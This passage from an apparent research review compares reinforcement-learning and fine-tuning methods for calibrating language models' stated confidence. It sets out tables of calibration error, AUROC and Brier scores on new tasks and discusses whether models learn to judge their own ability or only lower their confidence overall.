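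AUROC rose on both datasets, and on MedQA the confidence intervals before and after training do not overlap. AUROC was still far below the 0.859 the model reached on TriviaQA, so the model also lost much of its discrimination, unlike with RLCR. The trained probe, which had an AUROC of 0.817 on TriviaQA, lost even more.

Learned calibration also carried over to a different answer format. A model trained on questions with one answer had an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.662 when it had to give several answers to QAMPARI questions, compared with 0.532 and 0.605 for the untrained model. A model trained on several answers did better, with 0.106 and 0.727.

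### Whether calibration is separate from knowledge

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on math, then tested it on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts. They concluded that calibration is a learnable skill independent of factual knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.762 |
| Evenly weighted thresholds (RLCR's reward) | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.341 |
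| PPO critic's value | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.525 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.436 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.327 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 |

The evidence supports the claim fairly well for discrimination. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, although the model had gained no factual knowledge. The new AUROC was higher than Gemini's or Grok's, even though both answered about nine times as many questions correctly.

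The model was, however, poorly calibrated. Its accuracy was 5.8% and its ECE was 0.459, which implies an average confidence of about 52%. The same estimate gives 57% on BeyondAIME's math problems, where it was right 39.5% of the time. Its confidence was therefore only slightly lower on questions it almost always got wrong. Always stating 50% on those questions would have given a better Brier score (0.25 against 0.341), and always stating zero would have given 0.058.

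Wu and colleagues compare the small model's calibration error with Gemini's, but the two errors have different causes. Gemini's stated confidence was nearly 100% on everything, and it was right about half the time, whereas the small model's averaged about 50% and it was right one time in 17. To choose the right confidence for obscure facts, a model needs some knowledge of how rarely it gets them right, which it cannot learn from math problems.

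The PPO critic separates the two properties even further. It had a higher AUROC than the model's stated confidence but a much worse ECE.

### CalibSFT and CARE

CalibSFT, the fine-tuning stage that widens a model's range of confidences before reinforcement learning, comes closest to only lowering its confidence. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math and tested it on eight other datasets, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. Accuracy stayed between 43% and 47% throughout.

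| Training | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 |
| RLCR | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.311 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.182 | 0.713 | 0.232 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.240 | 0.699 | 0.251 |
| Rewarding Doubt with CalibSFT | 0.189 | 0.739 | 0.224 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on the new tasks but lowered AUROC, which it had raised from 0.72 to 0.80 on math. The training made the model less confident on all the tasks, but its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones only in math. Wang and colleagues see this as a limit of supervised training. Reinforcement learning after CalibSFT raised AUROC above its starting point, and both combinations in the table had better Brier scores than a constant confidence of 50%.

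Rodriguez and Rohrbach measured what CARE, their reward for ranking answers across questions, does for a user who accepts only the most confident answers.

| Training data | Method | Coverage at 5% error, new tasks | Area under risk-coverage curve | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | RLCR | 4.9% | 0.387 | 56.6% |
| | CARE | 15.9% | 0.377 | 53.6% |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 12.3% | 0.366 | 56.2% |
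| | CARE | 23.6% | 0.332 | 58.0% |

CARE kept an advantage on new tasks, but its coverage there was less than half its coverage on familiar ones, which was 42.4% after math training and 74.7% after HotpotQA training. With the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, coverage at 5% error rose from 4.9% to 8.8% after math training but fell from 7.8% to 5.0% after HotpotQA training.

The benefit of CARE's penalty for near-identical confidences seems tied to the training domain. Removing the penalty lowered coverage on math but raised coverage on other subjects from 15.9% to 18.5%. Accuracy on those subjects also rose by six points, which could explain the higher coverage.

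Coverage can also overstate transfer, because it is calculated using the best threshold for each dataset. A user who chose a threshold on math problems and kept it for medical questions could see a very different error rate.

### Agents that use tools

Calibration transferred better in Xuan and colleagues' search agents. They trained the agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested them on a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with the same copy of Wikipedia to search.

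| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| | Margin-separated | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| | Margin-separated | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.874 |
| | Margin-separated | 41.8% | 0.106 | 0.929 |

For all three models, the margin-separated reward gave a lower ECE and a higher AUROC on these questions than on the familiar datasets. This may be because an agent can see whether its search found the fact, and this clue works for any subject. Each trained agent's ECE and Brier score were again nearly identical, which suggests that the agents learned to sort answers into two groups more than to state graded probabilities.

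To check whether their method merely rescaled confidence, Xuan and colleagues compared it with temperature scaling, which lowered the 3B agent's ECE only from 0.610 to 0.583. But they set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it, so a stronger rescaling might have lowered ECE much more. The rise in AUROC under their method is better evidence that it did more than rescale confidence, since temperature scaling left AUROC unchanged.

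The agents also remained better calibrated than those rewarded only for correctness when live web search replaced the Wikipedia copy, and accuracy stayed within a percentage point. Calibration may be harder to transfer to a different kind of tool. On questions that every version of a 3B model got wrong, learning to search raised average confidence from 0.88 to 0.95 on Natural Questions, while learning to run code lowered it from 0.97 to 0.87 on AIME 2024. Xuan and colleagues trained a separate agent for code, so they did not test whether calibration transfers between tools. That agent had an ECE of 0.06 on MATH-500 but more than 0.5 on the harder AIME problems, so a change in difficulty can make calibration much worse even within one subject.

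### Competing explanations

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better than a separate classifier:

- The model reasons about its uncertainty before it states a confidence.
- Its accuracy changes during training, so its confidence has to keep adapting, which may make it more robust.
- The same network answers and judges, so the confidence can draw on the internal representations behind the answer.

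Reasoning helps calibration transfer to new tasks, but it is not essential. When the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model skipped its analysis, its average ECE on new tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26, still far below the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness. Asking the correctness-only model for an analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.39. Rewarding Doubt trains its model to write only a confidence number, and that model's discrimination also partly transferred.

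Damani and colleagues trained classifiers on HotpotQA solutions with and without RLCR's analyses. The analyses helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference at 7 billion, so a large enough classifier can get the same information from the solution alone.

Rewarding Doubt is also evidence that transfer doesn't require accuracy to change, since accuracy stayed constant during its training. Damani and colleagues came closest to testing this when they took a model that had already learned to answer and trained only its analysis and confidence. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.57, compared with 0.68 for RLCR, but it had reached only 0.53 on HotpotQA, so it had little discrimination to transfer.

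The evidence on shared representations is mixed. Probes, which read the answering model's activations, transferred poorly in experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Bani-Harouni and colleagues. Access to those activations is evidently not enough for good transfer, although a simple probe may use them less flexibly than the full model can.

A general lowering of confidence predicts the underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, which none of the three explanations accounts for. It could also explain some of the gain in AUROC. A model that states 100% confidence in nearly every answer may still contain information about which answers are likely to be wrong, and lowering its stated confidence can reveal that information. The correctness-only model trained on HotpotQA had such information about math. Its answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.78 on GSM8K, higher than RLCR's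 stated confidence on either. But on TriviaQA the same probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR, so the RLCR model was using other information there.

The most likely explanation is that training both lowers confidence in general, which produces most of the improvement in ECE on new tasks, and teaches the model to recognize some signs of error that many subjects share.

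### Measurements that could separate them

Comparing average confidence with accuracy on each dataset, before and after training, is the most direct way to check whether a model has learned to judge its own ability or only to report lower confidence in general. If it has learned to judge its ability, its confidence would fall most on the datasets where its accuracy is lowest, rather than by a similar amount on all of them.

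Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across their eight new datasets. It was 0.51 for RLCR alone and 0.73 when CalibSFT came before RLCR. With eight datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the second result is significant. Correlation also ignores how much confidence changes with accuracy. Average confidences of 50%, 51% and 52% on datasets with accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90% would correlate perfectly with accuracy. The slope, or how many points confidence rises for each point of accuracy, would be more informative. It is 1 for a calibrated model and 0.025 in this example.

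Pooling questions from all the datasets before calculating AUROC would test whether a model is more confident on easy subjects than on hard ones. The averages above do not measure this because they compare answers only within each dataset. Applying a single confidence threshold to the pooled questions would also be closer to how people use such a model.

Two further controls would measure how much lowering confidence helps by itself. Researchers could fit a simple rescaling of the untrained model's confidence on the training questions and apply it unchanged to the new tasks. They could also fine-tune a model on CalibSFT's confidence targets, shuffled among the questions, so that it learned the overall level of confidence but nothing about which answers are likely to be wrong. Any advantage of the properly trained model over these two controls would have to come from something other than lower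 confidence.
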